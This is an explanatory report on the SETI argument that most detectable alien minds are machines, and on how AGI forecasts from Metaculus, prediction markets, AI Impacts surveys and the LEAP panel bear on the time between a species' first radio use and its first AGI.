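# AGI forecasts since 2020 and the length of humanity's biological technological phase

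## The argument from the years between radio and artificial intelligence

In the search for extraterrestrial intelligence (SETI), astronomers look for other technological civilizations, mainly by scanning the sky with radio telescopes for signals that no star or gas cloud would produce. In more than sixty years they have found no confirmed signal. Most people in the field have pictured the senders as living creatures on planets rather like Earth. A small group of astronomers and philosophers instead supports the post-biological thesis, which holds that most intelligence in the universe, or at least most that people could detect, is artificial and descends from biological makers.

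Nobody has observed an alien of either kind, so the case for the thesis comes from the one technological species on record. Humans began to use radio in the 1890s, built electronic computers about fifty years later, and may be close to artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive work. In a galaxy whose oldest stars are more than ten billion years old, that is almost no time at all. If other species follow the same course, they spend only a moment as biological users of radio, and whatever comes next may last very long. As a list of premises, the argument runs:

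1. A species becomes detectable over interstellar distances when it begins to use radio.
2. Soon afterwards it builds thinking machines.
3. The machines outlast their biological makers by a wide margin.
4. So a mind that astronomers detect is probably a machine.

The last step of the argument relies on sampling. Seth Shostak, an astronomer at the SETI Institute and a persistent advocate of the argument, offered a conservative guess in an interview for Motherboard's *The Dominant Life Form in the Cosmos Is Probably Superintelligent Robots* that the average civilization uses radio for 10,000 years. If machines take over 150 years after a civilization starts using radio, an astronomer who finds that civilization at a random moment in those 10,000 years has a 1.5% chance of finding its biological founders still in charge.

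The argument works only if all three premises hold for species in general, which one example cannot establish. The first and third have already been challenged. Michael Garrett's 2025 paper on detection, described in Brian Koberlein's *Alien Civilizations May Only Be Detectable For A Cosmic Blink*, puts the detectable window at perhaps a decade or two. Centauri Dreams' *Does Artificial Intelligence Explain the Fermi Question?* (2024) covers a scenario in which AI brings down almost every civilization within 100 to 200 years, which would leave no long machine era to find. AGI forecasts bear on the second premise.

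### Dick and the Intelligence Principle

The historian of science Steven Dick gave the thesis its fullest early statement in *Bringing Culture to Cosmos* (2003). He credits earlier versions of the idea to MacGowan and Ordway and to the roboticist Hans Moravec. MacGowan and Ordway warned in 1966 that a biological society that builds highly intelligent automata must resign itself to their control. In 1988, Moravec used the word "postbiological" for a world that humanity's artificial descendants had taken over. Dick complained that nobody had worked out the idea's consequences on a cosmic timescale.

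Dick does so from three premises, which differ a little from the list above. The first is that other civilizations could be extremely old. Sun-like stars had formed within about a billion years of the Big Bang. If intelligence took another five billion years to evolve, as on Earth, it could have first appeared about seven and a half billion years ago. Other astronomers, using different methods, have estimated possible ages ranging from 1.7 to 8 billion years.

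The second premise is that technological civilizations last longer than 100 years and probably much longer. Dick admits that the evidence is thin, since the only data point is humanity, which in 2003 had used radio for about a century. Beyond that, Dick can only list hazards. An impact large enough to bring down civilization might come every 300,000 years, and mass extinctions every few tens of millions. A civilization that had settled space could survive both, which raises the upper limit to billions of years and leaves a range too wide to be much use as an estimate.

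The third premise is that cultural evolution overtakes biological evolution and ends in something beyond biological intelligence. Dick looked for a theory of cultural evolution to support this but found none that was generally accepted, so he postulated the Intelligence Principle. It holds that cultures evolve mainly through efforts to preserve, increase and pass on what they know and how well they think. In Dick's words, "to the extent intelligence can be improved, it will be improved." Dick reasoned that knowledge brings advantage, so a society that could raise its intelligence but chooses not to puts itself in danger from societies that do raise theirs.

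That is plausible where rivals exist, but less so for a species that has one government or can make and keep an agreement to stop. Dick considers moral restraint, citing Francis Fukuyama's case for regulating biotechnology, and replies that such objections may weaken over the longer term. Dick's long timescale makes this reply easier to accept, because it is much harder to imagine a ban on thinking machines lasting a thousand years than fifty.

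Dick's paper divides civilizations into three stages by age. A civilization is biological for its first 100 years, a hybrid of organism and machine between 100 and 1,000 years, and almost certainly postbiological after that. Dick counts from the electronic computer, treating it as nearly simultaneous with radio, but on Earth the two came half a century apart. In 2026 humanity is 81 years past its first computer and therefore still biological, though it would be a hybrid if the count began with its first radio transmissions, about 131 years ago.

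Dick derives the most quoted number in the literature from these stages. If biological technological civilizations last on the order of a thousand years and their successors a billion, then only one civilization in a million is biological. The thousand-year figure has some connection to human history, but the billion-year figure is based on how old a civilization could be, and no observation shows that any has lasted that long.

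Ćirković and Bradbury later built on the principle in *Galactic Gradients, Postbiological Evolution and the Apparent Failure of SETI*. They assume that advanced civilizations care above all about processing information. Computation takes less energy in the cold, so they expect such civilizations to move toward the outer parts of the galaxy, and they advise astronomers to search there. Any flaw in the assumption would also weaken this advice.

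### How short an interval Shostak expected

Shostak's version puts more weight on speed. In the abstract of his 2009 conference paper *What ET Will Look Like and Why We Should Care*, he says that a species develops synthetic intelligence "shortly after" it invents communication technology, so searches of habitable planets may be chasing "a very short-lived prey." A paper with nearly the same title followed in *Acta Astronautica* in 2010. *ET machines sought by astronomer*, Astrobio.net's report on that paper, quotes Shostak as saying that a society able to make contact is "at most only a few hundred years" from turning to artificial intelligence.

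Shostak also gives reasons for the third premise. Machines can be repaired indefinitely, each new one can start with everything its predecessor knew, and none of them needs a planet with liquid water. They also improve quickly. Shostak expects that five years after the first machine with the intellect of one human, a successor will be more intelligent than all of humanity combined. These are reasons why machines could last, but they do not show that machines would go on wanting to or would survive conflicts with one another.

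Estimates of the interval vary. Shostak told BBC News in 2010, in remarks that Marketplace reprinted, that thinking machines come "within a few hundred years of inventing radio," and added that humans would probably build them in this century. Counting from 1895, this century ends 205 years after the invention of radio. An essay for Caltech alumni that makes the same argument gives the interval as "within two centuries." Shostak's introduction to the SETI Institute's *The True Nature of Aliens*, a collection of papers from a 2015 symposium, gives it as "within a century or two" of radio transmitters and lasers.

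Shostak gave the most precise version of this argument to Motherboard in 2014. He said a civilization that invents radio will have computers within 50 years, and probably AI another 50 to 100 years after that. This adds up to 100 to 150 years from radio to AI.

Shostak's first 50 years match Earth's history. The first computer dates from 1945, 50 years after 1895, according to Smithsonian magazine's *SETI and the Rise of the Machines*. Adding the next 50 to 100 years puts AI between 1995 and 2045. By 2014, nearly two decades of that span had passed without AGI, so only the upper part of the estimate, roughly 120 to 150 years, was still possible for Earth. Shostak's remark in the 2010 report that consumer computers would have the processing power of a human brain by 2040 fits that range if processing power is enough, since 2040 is 145 years after 1895.

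None of this was a careful forecast. According to Smithsonian magazine, Shostak relied in a conference talk on AI researchers who expected AGI within 20 to 50 years, and he conceded that it was "a very speculative talk." But the argument already assumed a short interval of 100 to 150 years. The AGI forecasts of the 2020s imply roughly 130 to 160 years, which is at the upper end of that estimate or slightly past it. They look like a dramatic shortening only if one takes "a few hundred years" as the original claim.

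### Schneider's short window and Rees's sliver of time

The philosopher Susan Schneider named the second premise the "short window observation." Motherboard paraphrases it as the idea that once a society learns to transmit radio signals, it is probably close to upgrading its own biology. KET's *Alien Minds* (2017), a Kentucky broadcaster's account of a talk by Schneider, puts the window at "a few hundred years" and credits the idea to Dick. But that wording is much closer to Shostak's from 2010, and Dick's own paper allows up to a thousand years. In her own essay, Nautilus' *It May Not Feel Like Anything To Be an Alien* (2020), Schneider writes that the transition "may take only a few hundred years," judging from the human case, which she says is the only example available.

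In Shostak's account, people build their successors at the end of the window, while Schneider gives as much attention to people who replace parts of their own brains until little biology remains. Schneider therefore prefers "postbiological" to "artificial", because a brain enhanced by wholly biological means could be superintelligent without being what most people would call an AI.

Schneider's claim is also narrower. Schneider (2015), in *Alien minds*, says that the most sophisticated civilizations will be postbiological, and in UConn Today's *Philosopher Ponders ‘Alien Minds’ for NASA* she stresses that she means only the most advanced ones. Dick's claim is about the majority of intelligent life, and Shostak's is about the signals that a telescope might pick up, so one of the three claims could be true while another is false. If most species died out before building AI but a handful of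 very old ones did not, Schneider would be right about the most advanced civilizations. Whether Dick was right would then depend on how long that handful lasted, and whether Shostak was right would depend on whether they transmitted anything.

In *SETI*, the Cambridge cosmologist Martin Rees reaches Shostak's conclusion with a longer interval. Rees writes that human technological civilization goes back millennia at most, and that it may be "only one or two more centuries" before inorganic intelligence overtakes or transcends humans. He counts those centuries from the present, not from the start of radio as Shostak does. Counted from 2018, the year of the talk from which Rees partly adapted the essay, they end between about 2118 and 2218, or some 220 to 320 years after 1895. Electronic descendants could then continue for billions of years, so a search would be very unlikely to catch an alien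 civilization in the "brief sliver of time" when it was still organic.

Rees's argument allows the interval to be long by human standards. In Scientific American's *Most Aliens May Be Artificial Intelligence, Not Life as We Know It*, he and the astrophysicist Mario Livio note that some futurists expect AI to dominate within decades and others within centuries, and that either is an instant compared with the time evolution took to produce humans. If they are right, a forecast that moves AGI forward by fifty years should hardly affect the conclusion.

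### Three intervals on one timeline

The sources use the words "window", "sliver" and "lifetime", but not always for the same stretch of time. This section therefore distinguishes three quantities. The radio-to-AI interval, **T**, is the number of years from a species' first use of radio to its first AGI. The coexistence window, **C**, is the number of years after AGI during which its biological makers still exist as a technological civilization. The machine lifetime, **M**, is the number of years an artificial civilization lasts after AGI. For Earth, the three quantities are as follows.

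| Year | Event | Place in the intervals |
|---|---|---|
| 1895 | Guglielmo Marconi's early wireless transmissions | T begins |
| 1945 | First computer | 50 years into T |
| 2026 | Present | 131 years into T, if no existing system counts as AGI |
| Forecast | First AGI | T ends; C and M begin |
| Unknown | Humans no longer exist as a technological civilization | C ends |
| Unknown | The artificial civilization ends | M ends |

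The last two rows need not come in that order. The third premise means that M is far longer than T and C together. If humans outlived their machines, C would be longer than M and the premise would be false for Earth. Schneider's route also complicates C, because people who gradually become machines do not live alongside them.

M is easy to confuse with L, the last term of the Drake equation. The equation estimates how many civilizations in the galaxy astronomers could detect. It multiplies the rate at which suitable stars form by a series of fractions (those with planets, life, intelligence and technology) and then by L. Dick uses L for the whole lifetime of a technological civilization, and Rees uses it for the time during which the civilization releases signals into space. Here L has Rees's meaning. A machine civilization that lasted a billion years but stopped releasing signals after a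 thousand years would have a very large M and a small L, and astronomers would almost certainly miss it.

T is the only one of the three quantities with a known beginning. For Earth, this report counts T from 1895, though a different start date, such as that of the first powerful transmitters, would change the count. The years since then have already passed, and the rest of T depends on when AGI arrives. Forecasters usually spread their probability of that over many years. The usual summary is the median forecast, the year by which a forecaster gives AGI a 50% chance of having arrived.

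A hypothetical forecaster gives AGI a 10% chance of existing by 2028, 50% by 2035 and 90% by 2070. Subtracting 1895 from these years gives a median T of 140 years and a range of 133 to 175 years. The range is lopsided because AGI cannot arrive in the past but can always arrive later than expected. The forecaster sees an even chance that AGI will not exist by 2035, so the headline "AGI by 2035" would misreport the forecast.

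A median has a practical advantage over an average, because someone who thinks there is a 20% chance that nobody ever builds AGI has no average arrival date but can still have a median. But two forecasters can give the same median year when one means a system that passes a set of tests and the other means a system that can do every job, so a value of T means little unless the forecaster says what counts as AGI.

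## Crowd forecasts and prediction markets, 2020 to 2026

Since 2020, users of Metaculus, a website where anyone can register and predict future events, have been estimating when the "first general AI system" will arrive. This widely quoted forecast counts a system only if it passes four named tests. Because of what the tests include and leave out, a system could pass them well before or well after machines take over most human thinking.

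### From many curves to one date

Each forecaster on Metaculus enters a probability curve, and the platform combines the curves. The simplest way is to average the probabilities for each date and find the year in which the average reaches 50%.

Suppose Ana gives AGI a 60% chance of arriving by 2032 and an 80% chance by 2040. Ben says 50% and 65%, and Carla says 2% and 5%. Their average is 37% for 2032 and 50% for 2040, so the group's median is 2040. But the middle of their three personal medians is Ben's, 2032. A journalist could call either year "the median forecast". They differ by eight years because the middle median doesn't depend on how unlikely Carla thinks AGI is by 2040.

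Metaculus also scores forecasts, which gives people a reason to come back and update them, according to The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*. Under a well-designed scoring rule, forecasters score best on average by entering their true beliefs.

On a prediction market, people trade contracts. A contract might pay $1 if AGI arrives before 2030 and nothing otherwise. If it trades at 30 cents, people usually read the price as a 30% chance. A trader who thinks the chance is 50% expects to profit by buying, which pushes the price up. Traders who stake more have more influence, whereas a forecasting platform can count each person once, however rich or confident. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organization RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) note that both methods draw on research showing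 that groups of skilled generalists can match or beat experts on well-specified questions.

### Four tests and a model car

Forecasting began on August 23, 2020, when Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) opened. The full rules also appear in Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a copy of the question on a market that uses play money. A single system must do all of the following:

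1. Pass a two-hour Turing test, in which human judges exchange text, images and audio with it and try to expose it as a machine. The test is adversarial, meaning that the judges have instructions to ask difficult questions that favor the human participants.
2. Assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4, or something equivalent, when someone gives it suitable robotic hardware and human-readable instructions.
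3. Average at least 90% on a benchmark by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues that covers many academic and professional subjects.
4. Solve at least 90% of the interview-level programming problems in APPS, a coding benchmark, counting only one answer to each.

The system must also be integrated, rather than a bundle of specialized programs. For example, it must be able to report on its progress while it builds the car.

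The question is settled when someone demonstrates the system, its developers credibly state that it would pass, or a committee of the question's author and two AI experts decides by majority vote. The official date is the day the system and its abilities first became public, even if the committee decides later.

The model car test differs from the other criteria because it requires physical dexterity. Software could take over a country's accounting, legal work, programming and scientific research while robots still struggled to assemble small plastic parts. The Metaculus question would then not count any system as general AI, although machines did most of the cognitive work. Its resolution date would be the wrong one to use for the argument from radio to AI, because a civilization whose machines do its thinking is already well on the way to being post-biological, even if they cannot assemble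 a model car.

On the other hand, none of the tests requires a system to spend weeks on a project, learn a job or discover anything. Sarma and colleagues consider the tests easier to meet than many common definitions of AGI. They add that forecasting platforms need narrow, checkable targets, which probably makes crowd forecasts earlier than those from surveys with broader definitions. Nobody knows whether these omissions make the forecast date earlier by more than the robot test makes it later.

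Metaculus has a second question, about a "weakly general" system, that does not require a robot. Its tests include solving the math section of the SAT from a picture and exploring all 24 rooms of the video game Montezuma's Revenge. In 2023, The Decoder reported that the median forecast for this weaker system was January 2026. Metaculus still listed the question as open in mid-2026 or later, with a median of September 3, 2027.

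The same page also gives users' estimate that the first superintelligent AI will arrive about 28 months after weakly general AI. Counting from September 2027, that gives January 2030, ten months before their median for the first "general" system. Medians do not add up exactly in this way, and only 357 people answered the question about superintelligence, against about 1,900 for general AI. But if the order is not an accident, the general question must require something besides intelligence, and the robot that has to build the model car is the obvious candidate.

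### How the median moved

The table tracks forecasts on the Metaculus question about the first general AI system. The readings come from Metaculus, press and research reports, and *When Will the First General AI System Be Devised*, a dated copy of the question page on the reference site Longterm Wiki.

| Time of reading | Median date | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | About 2070 | Sarma and colleagues |
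| 2022 | Mid-2057 | The Decoder |
| 2023 | October 2031 | The Decoder |
| Early 2025 or before | April 2030 | Metaculus |
| February 26, 2026 | April 2033 | Longterm Wiki |
| March 15, 2026 | September 2032 | Longterm Wiki |
| Mid-2026 or later | November 2030 | Metaculus |

Another copy from early 2026, also kept by Longterm Wiki, shows August 2032. Over a few months, headlines could therefore have accurately reported three different dates.

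The big change came between 2022 and 2023, when the median forecast moved about 26 years closer in a single year. The Decoder put this down to recent advances, especially in language models. OpenAI had released ChatGPT in November 2022 and GPT-4 the following March.

Every reading in the table since then falls between 2030 and 2033. The median moved about three years later, then earlier again. Although the forecast date has not moved steadily earlier, the remaining wait has shrunk from more than eight years in 2023 to little more than four in the latest reading. If the November 2030 date proved right, Earth's radio-to-AI interval would be about 135 years, compared with 175 years for the 2070 date.

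The spread has also narrowed. In the latest reading, the middle half of forecasters' probability runs from late March 2028 to October 2036. When the median was April 2030, it ran from October 2026 to April 2038, and another 1.7% of the probability lay beyond 2199, which covers the possibility that AGI takes centuries or never comes.

Some of this movement may come from new participants joining rather than existing ones changing their minds. On the weakly general question, the number of forecasters grew from about 20 to 747 by 2023. The 2020 figures are therefore a poor guide to what a crowd of the present size would have predicted then.

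### Betting on an announcement

Real-money traders mostly bet on what companies say, which is easier to check than intelligence. Solflare's *When will any company achieve AGI?* gives the terms of a market on Kalshi, a US exchange for contracts on future events. The market pays out if any company, public or private, officially announces that it has achieved AGI. The announcement must be explicit, and phrases such as "AGI-like" or "near-AGI" do not count. Around June 2026, traders put the chance of such an announcement at 64% before 2029, 71% before 2030 and 73% before 2031.

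These percentages are much higher than Metaculus's forecast suggests, but a small startup could settle the market with one press release claiming AGI. A company could also build AGI and avoid the word for legal or commercial reasons. Traders give only two percentage points to the whole of 2030, which is strange for a technology forecast. Perhaps they think any company willing to claim AGI will do so soon, or perhaps few people trade the later contracts.

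A narrower Kalshi market, listed in Solflare's *When will OpenAI achieve AGI?*, depends on an announcement by OpenAI alone. In spring 2026 its prices implied a 15% chance of that announcement before 2027, 26% before 2028 and 44% before 2030. Quoting 44% or 71% as the market's probability of AGI before 2030 is misleading because it leaves out the announcement each contract depends on.

Play-money markets address the timing of AGI more directly, though their traders have less at stake. Traders on Manifold saw an even chance of AGI before or after 2036, according to The Information. Manifold's copy of the Metaculus question, which has nearly the same rules, also gives an expected date of about 2036, more than five years after the latest Metaculus median. Part of the gap arises because Manifold's figure is an average, and a few very late dates make an average much later but barely move a median.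 The market also has few traders.

Vague terms can distort a market's price. On Manifold's *AGI When?*, one trader bet heavily on "after 2025", then worried that an arrival in 2051 or later might not count. *Forecasting AGI*, a post on the Alignment Forum, compares the Metaculus tests with another Manifold market, which defines AGI as able to perform any intellectual task that a human can. That definition is closer to what most people mean by AGI than the strict Metaculus tests are, but it leaves far more to the judge.

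### The 2030 median among AI Futures respondents

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for the scenario *AI 2027*, runs a yearly survey with the publication AI Digest. *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, which launched the 2026 round at forecast2026.ai, reports that respondents to the 2025 round gave a median forecast of 2030 for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI).

According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, AI Digest recruited most of the 421 forecasters through its posts on X and its newsletter. Nearly three quarters claimed some professional or academic experience in AI, and 80% of those had five years or less. Half of the participants expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2030, and 90% expected it by 2040. Three quarters gave more than a 10% chance that it would lead to an extremely bad outcome such as human extinction.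 Epoch calls this combination of views fairly common in the AI safety community, but few people outside that community share it.

Even here the threshold is uncertain. Epoch AI defines HLMI as unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, apparently including physical work. The AI Futures Project describes it as AI that beats humans at every cognitive task. The definitions again differ on whether physical work counts, which could change the forecast date by years.

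The AI Futures Project notes that the group predicted most 2025 benchmark scores about right, which would "naively" suggest that HLMI is on track for 2030. But participants who expected HLMI after 2030 predicted the year's results about as well as those who expected it sooner. People can agree on next year's scores and still disagree by decades about how long it will take to get from high scores to a machine that can do everything, so predicting the scores well doesn't show whose HLMI forecast is right.

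### Who takes part and what they gain

Averaging forecasts cancels errors that point in different directions, but not an error that everyone shares. People who forecast AGI are self-selected, and Sarma and colleagues warn that the pools may lean toward particular kinds of technologists. That could make the dates too early, but it could also mean that the participants know more than the public does. Enthusiasm has not recently led to overestimates. Todd (2026) found in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that most forecasters expected slower progress than AI made over the previous 18 months. Selection is a good reason to distrust the exact year, but it is not enough to determine whether that year is too early or too late.

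The Metaculus question's criteria are also dated, since they still rely on benchmarks released in 2020 and 2021. Sarma and colleagues observe that scores on leading benchmarks often reach their ceiling within two years, and that test questions leak into training data. A high score is therefore weaker evidence of general ability than it seemed when the question opened. The wording has also changed. An older version required at least 75% in every subject of the knowledge test in addition to the 90% average, but Longterm Wiki's copy from February 2026 includes only the average.

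Metaculus's good record comes from questions that have already resolved, mostly over short periods, but a forecaster who predicts AGI in 2070 will not learn for decades whether that was a good answer. The delay also distorts prices in prediction markets. Suppose a trader is certain that AGI will not arrive by the end of 2050 and could earn 4% a year elsewhere. At the end of 2026, a "no" contract that pays $1 in 24 years is worth 39 cents to that trader. If "yes" costs 60 cents and "no" costs 40, the trader will not bet, so the market could show a 60% chance of AGI by 2050 without attracting a trader who thinks the chance is zero.

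An exchange can reduce this effect by paying interest on stakes. The effect also shrinks as the deadline approaches. By the same calculation, the price of a contract that ends in 2030 could be wrong by at most about 15 cents. Prices are therefore a better guide to whether AGI will arrive this decade than to whether it will arrive in 2050 or 2100.

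## Surveys of researchers and forecasting panels

The main advantage of surveys is that their organizers can choose whom to ask, whereas anyone can forecast on Metaculus. Organizers can also ask about 2050 or 2100 without tying up anyone's money, as a prediction market would, but they don't pay respondents for being right.

### How AI Impacts turns answers into a date

Since 2016 the researcher Katja Grace has led four large surveys of people who publish AI research. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) describes the third. Grace's group collected the names of researchers who published in 2022 at six leading venues for AI research, found email addresses for 92% of them, and offered $50 for taking part. The group had 18,459 working addresses, and 2,778 people (15%) answered at least one question. The 2022 survey covered only two of those venues and drew 738 respondents.

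To keep the survey short, AI Impacts gives each respondent a random selection of the questions. In 2023, 1,714 people answered the question about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which requires machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Another 774 answered the question about full automation of labor, which applies the same standard to every occupation. Both questions are about what is feasible, whether or not anyone uses the machines.

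Each respondent supplies three pairs of a year and a probability. Half estimate how many years it will take for the chance of HLMI to reach 10%, 50% and 90%, while the other half estimate the chance of HLMI within 10, 20 and 40 years.

To get a forecast for every year from each person's three points, AI Impacts fits a gamma distribution, a smooth curve that statisticians often use for waiting times. The chance of the milestone arriving close to *t* years from now is proportional to *t*^(*k*−1) × *e*^(−*t*/θ), where *k* sets the shape of the curve and θ stretches it in time. Adding up these chances from today to a given year gives the probability that the milestone has arrived by then. AI Impacts chooses the *k* and θ that minimize the squared gaps between these probabilities and the three from the person's answers.

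A respondent might give 5, 20 and 50 years for a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of HLMI, the median answers to the fixed-probability version of the question in 2023. With *k* at 1.5 and θ at 17 years, the curve gives about 10%, 50% and 88% at those points. Some other answers fit badly, because a curve with two adjustable numbers cannot pass through every set of three points. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, found a respondent who gave a 90% chance at 150 years but whose fitted curve gave 99.98%. But when Adamczewski used curves flexible enough to match every answer, the overall result barely changed.

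The last step is to average all the curves year by year, as with Ana, Ben and Carla, and find the year in which the average reaches 50%. Averaging the years themselves would be misleading because a few people entered enormous numbers. The median respondent expected a 50% chance of HLMI in 20 years, but the mean answer was 1,310 years.

Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, report these results:

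| Survey | Respondents | 10% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of full automation of labor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 738 | 2029 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2027 | 2047 | 2116 |

The HLMI median moved 13 years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, after moving by only one year between 2016 and 2022. The obvious explanation is the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4 between the last two surveys. The wider range of venues does not seem to be the reason, since Grace and colleagues found it had no notable effect on opinion.

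But the same researchers' forecasts for particular tasks hardly changed. For the 32 tasks that appeared in both surveys, such as folding laundry, the expected date moved one year earlier on average, and for 11 of them it moved later. The flatness of the HLMI curve may explain part of the contrast. In 2023 the average curve reached 50% in 2047 and 80% in 2110, rising by less than half a percentage point a year between those dates. On a curve that flat, a small change in the estimated probability of HLMI can move a forecast date by a decade.

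The fourth survey took place in December 2024, but its results were not published until September 2026. According to Todd, more than 1,000 researchers took part, and their median date for AI solving a famous open problem in mathematics was about 2054, 28 years after it happened. For most of 2026, people still cited the 2023 survey's headline date of 2047, as Sarma and colleagues did in their April review.

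### Asking for a year or for a chance

Forecasts differ greatly depending on whether a survey fixes the years or the probabilities, even though both versions ask about the same belief. In 2023, people who were given fixed probabilities and filled in years put the 50% point for HLMI 17 years away, in 2040, while those who were given fixed years and filled in probabilities put it 34 years away, in 2057.

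The effect appears throughout the survey. When Grace and colleagues asked for the chance that machines could replace retail salespeople by 2043, the median answer was 50%. Adamczewski shows that when they asked other respondents for the year in which that chance would reach 50%, about 85% named 2043 or an earlier year.

Grace and colleagues do not know which version is more accurate, so they give both equal weight. The 2047 date is a compromise between two sets of answers that differ by 17 years. The shift toward earlier dates since 2022 is more reliable than the 2047 date itself, because even the later of the two 2023 figures, 34 years, gives 2057, which is earlier than the previous survey's combined date of 2060.

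### Why tasks and occupations differ by 69 years

The gap between the last two columns of the table is a larger puzzle. An occupation consists of tasks, so once machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they should be able to do every occupation too. Full automation of labor should therefore arrive no later than HLMI, but researchers put it 69 years later in the 2023 survey and 104 years later in the 2022 survey.

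AI Impacts put the HLMI question to some respondents and the automation question to others, so no individual respondent contradicted themselves. It assigned the questions at random and both groups were large, so chance differences between the groups cannot plausibly explain a gap of decades, and something about the questions must have caused it.

Grace and colleagues say they cannot account for the gap, but they suggest several possible causes. One is that only the HLMI question includes the instruction to assume that science continues "without major negative disruption." People who answered about occupations may have allowed for wars or other disasters. This is unlikely to be the whole explanation. In Adamczewski's reconstruction of the 2023 results, the chance of HLMI by 2110 is 80% and the chance of full automation by then is 50%. For disruption alone to explain that difference, respondents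 would have to believe there is a more than one-in-three chance that something stops automation for the rest of this century.

The 2047 date assumes that AI progress continues undisturbed, and a deliberate halt to development could count as a disruption. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a November 2026 survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favored slowing or stopping work on the most advanced systems. If they got their way, the 2047 date would be too early.

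Another possible cause is the order of the questions. Before giving a date for full automation, respondents estimated when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They also named an occupation they expected to be among the last to be automated. This draws attention to the hardest cases, all of which must be automated before full automation is reached. The largest group of occupations named was in computing and mathematics, the respondents' own field.

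Respondents may also have misinterpreted the question. Some may have thought of physical work when picturing a surgeon but not when picturing a "task". Others may have estimated when employers would replace staff, even though the instructions were to consider only feasibility.

Another weakness of the 2116 date is that it matches hardly anybody's opinion. Adamczewski found that the probabilities people gave for full automation by 2080 or 2100 cluster near 0% and near 100%. Their average is close to 50% around the end of the century, but this mostly reflects the relative size of the two groups. Answers to the HLMI question also vary widely, but they don't split so clearly.

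A writer can therefore accurately cite the survey's HLMI date, 2047, to make AGI sound close, or its date for full automation, 2116, to make it sound remote. Adamczewski found that writers have reported the HLMI result far more widely. The choice of date also changes the radio-to-AI interval. Counting from 1895, the interval is 152 years with the HLMI date, just past the top of Shostak's 2014 estimate, and 221 years with the date for full automation.

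Adamczewski proposes treating the two questions as measures of the same thing and pooling the answers, which gives a 20% chance by 2048, a 50% chance by 2073 and an 80% chance by 2103. Adamczewski prefers that people quote the 20% and 80% dates rather than the median, because they show how unsure the researchers are. Pooling makes sense if the gap between the answers comes only from wording, but it mixes two different events if some respondents were forecasting when employers would adopt the machines. The pooled dates also depend on taking the median of the curves instead of their average, a choice in which Adamczewski expresses very low confidence.

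The HLMI question suits the argument from radio to AI better than the other question does, because the argument concerns when a species can build thinking machines, not when all its occupations are automated. But HLMI is a higher bar than AGI. A system could match people across most cognitive work while still being too expensive to replace them or unable to wire a house. The same researchers would presumably give an earlier date than 2047 for AGI.

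Surveyed researchers are less confident than Shostak that far more capable machines will follow within five years. AI Impacts asked 282 people to suppose that HLMI exists and estimate how soon machines would be vastly better than humans at every profession. The median answers were a 10% chance within two years and a 60% chance within thirty.

### Who answers, and how much they know

Because 85% of the invited researchers did not reply, the results could mislead if people with strong views about AI were more likely to respond. AI Impacts' *FAQ* gives reasons to think this effect is small. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", and 95% of those who answered any question finished the survey. Only about 10% said they were particularly interested in the social impact of smarter-than-human machines.

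Researchers who did their undergraduate degrees in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than the rest, but they were only 84% as likely as the average person to respond. This imbalance probably makes the forecast dates slightly too late.

Even a representative sample of AI researchers may not be good at forecasting, since, as Grace and colleagues point out, building AI is a different skill from predicting it. The spread of answers suggests that knowledge of the field does not settle when HLMI will arrive. Among respondents asked for the chance of HLMI within 20 years, about 15% said 4% or less, and another 15% said 75% or more. Yet when respondents were asked how far they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about the timing, 44% replied "not much." Grace recommends treating the forecasts as rough estimates.

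Forecasts can vary greatly depending on who is asked. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) compared US adults with the staff of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. Over half of the staff expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their current work by 2030, against 5% of US workers. Some of that gap may come from differences between jobs, since a programmer and a nurse asked about their own work are forecasting different things. But the two groups also disagreed on a question that did not depend on their jobs, with 91% of the staff and 39% of US adults saying that AI would be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. As with the forecasting platforms, the difference could reflect better knowledge, self-selection or both.

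### A panel date that assumes AGI arrives

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) tries to avoid some of these problems by questioning the same people repeatedly. Its members include AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists and superforecasters, people with outstanding records at predicting events such as elections and wars. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the panel's eighth wave, which ran from April 20 to May 11, 2026.

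LEAP's definition of AGI is more exact than most. In every occupation that is not mainly physical, a commercially available system must outperform a 90th-percentile professional, by 2025 standards, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks. Running it must cost no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labor. Unlike HLMI, it does not have to do physical work or be cheaper than a person. A footnote to the same report describes the threshold as beating the "top human performance" on the vast majority of such tasks, which is a higher standard than the 90th percentile.

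The panelists first estimated the probability that, before 2100, more than half of LEAP's panelists will agree that AGI exists. The median expert said 80%. They then gave the year in which they would expect this, assuming it happens before 2100. The experts' median was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave a probability of 80%, with a slightly earlier median year of 2047.

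The 2050 date assumes that AGI arrives this century, so it leaves out the 20% chance that it does not. An expert who holds both median views gives AGI a 40% chance of arriving by 2050, which is half of the 80% chance that it arrives this century. The same calculation gives a 20% chance by 2039 and 60% by 2065, so the median without that assumption is in the late 2050s. A headline such as "experts expect AGI by 2050" wrongly implies that the chance by then is better than even.

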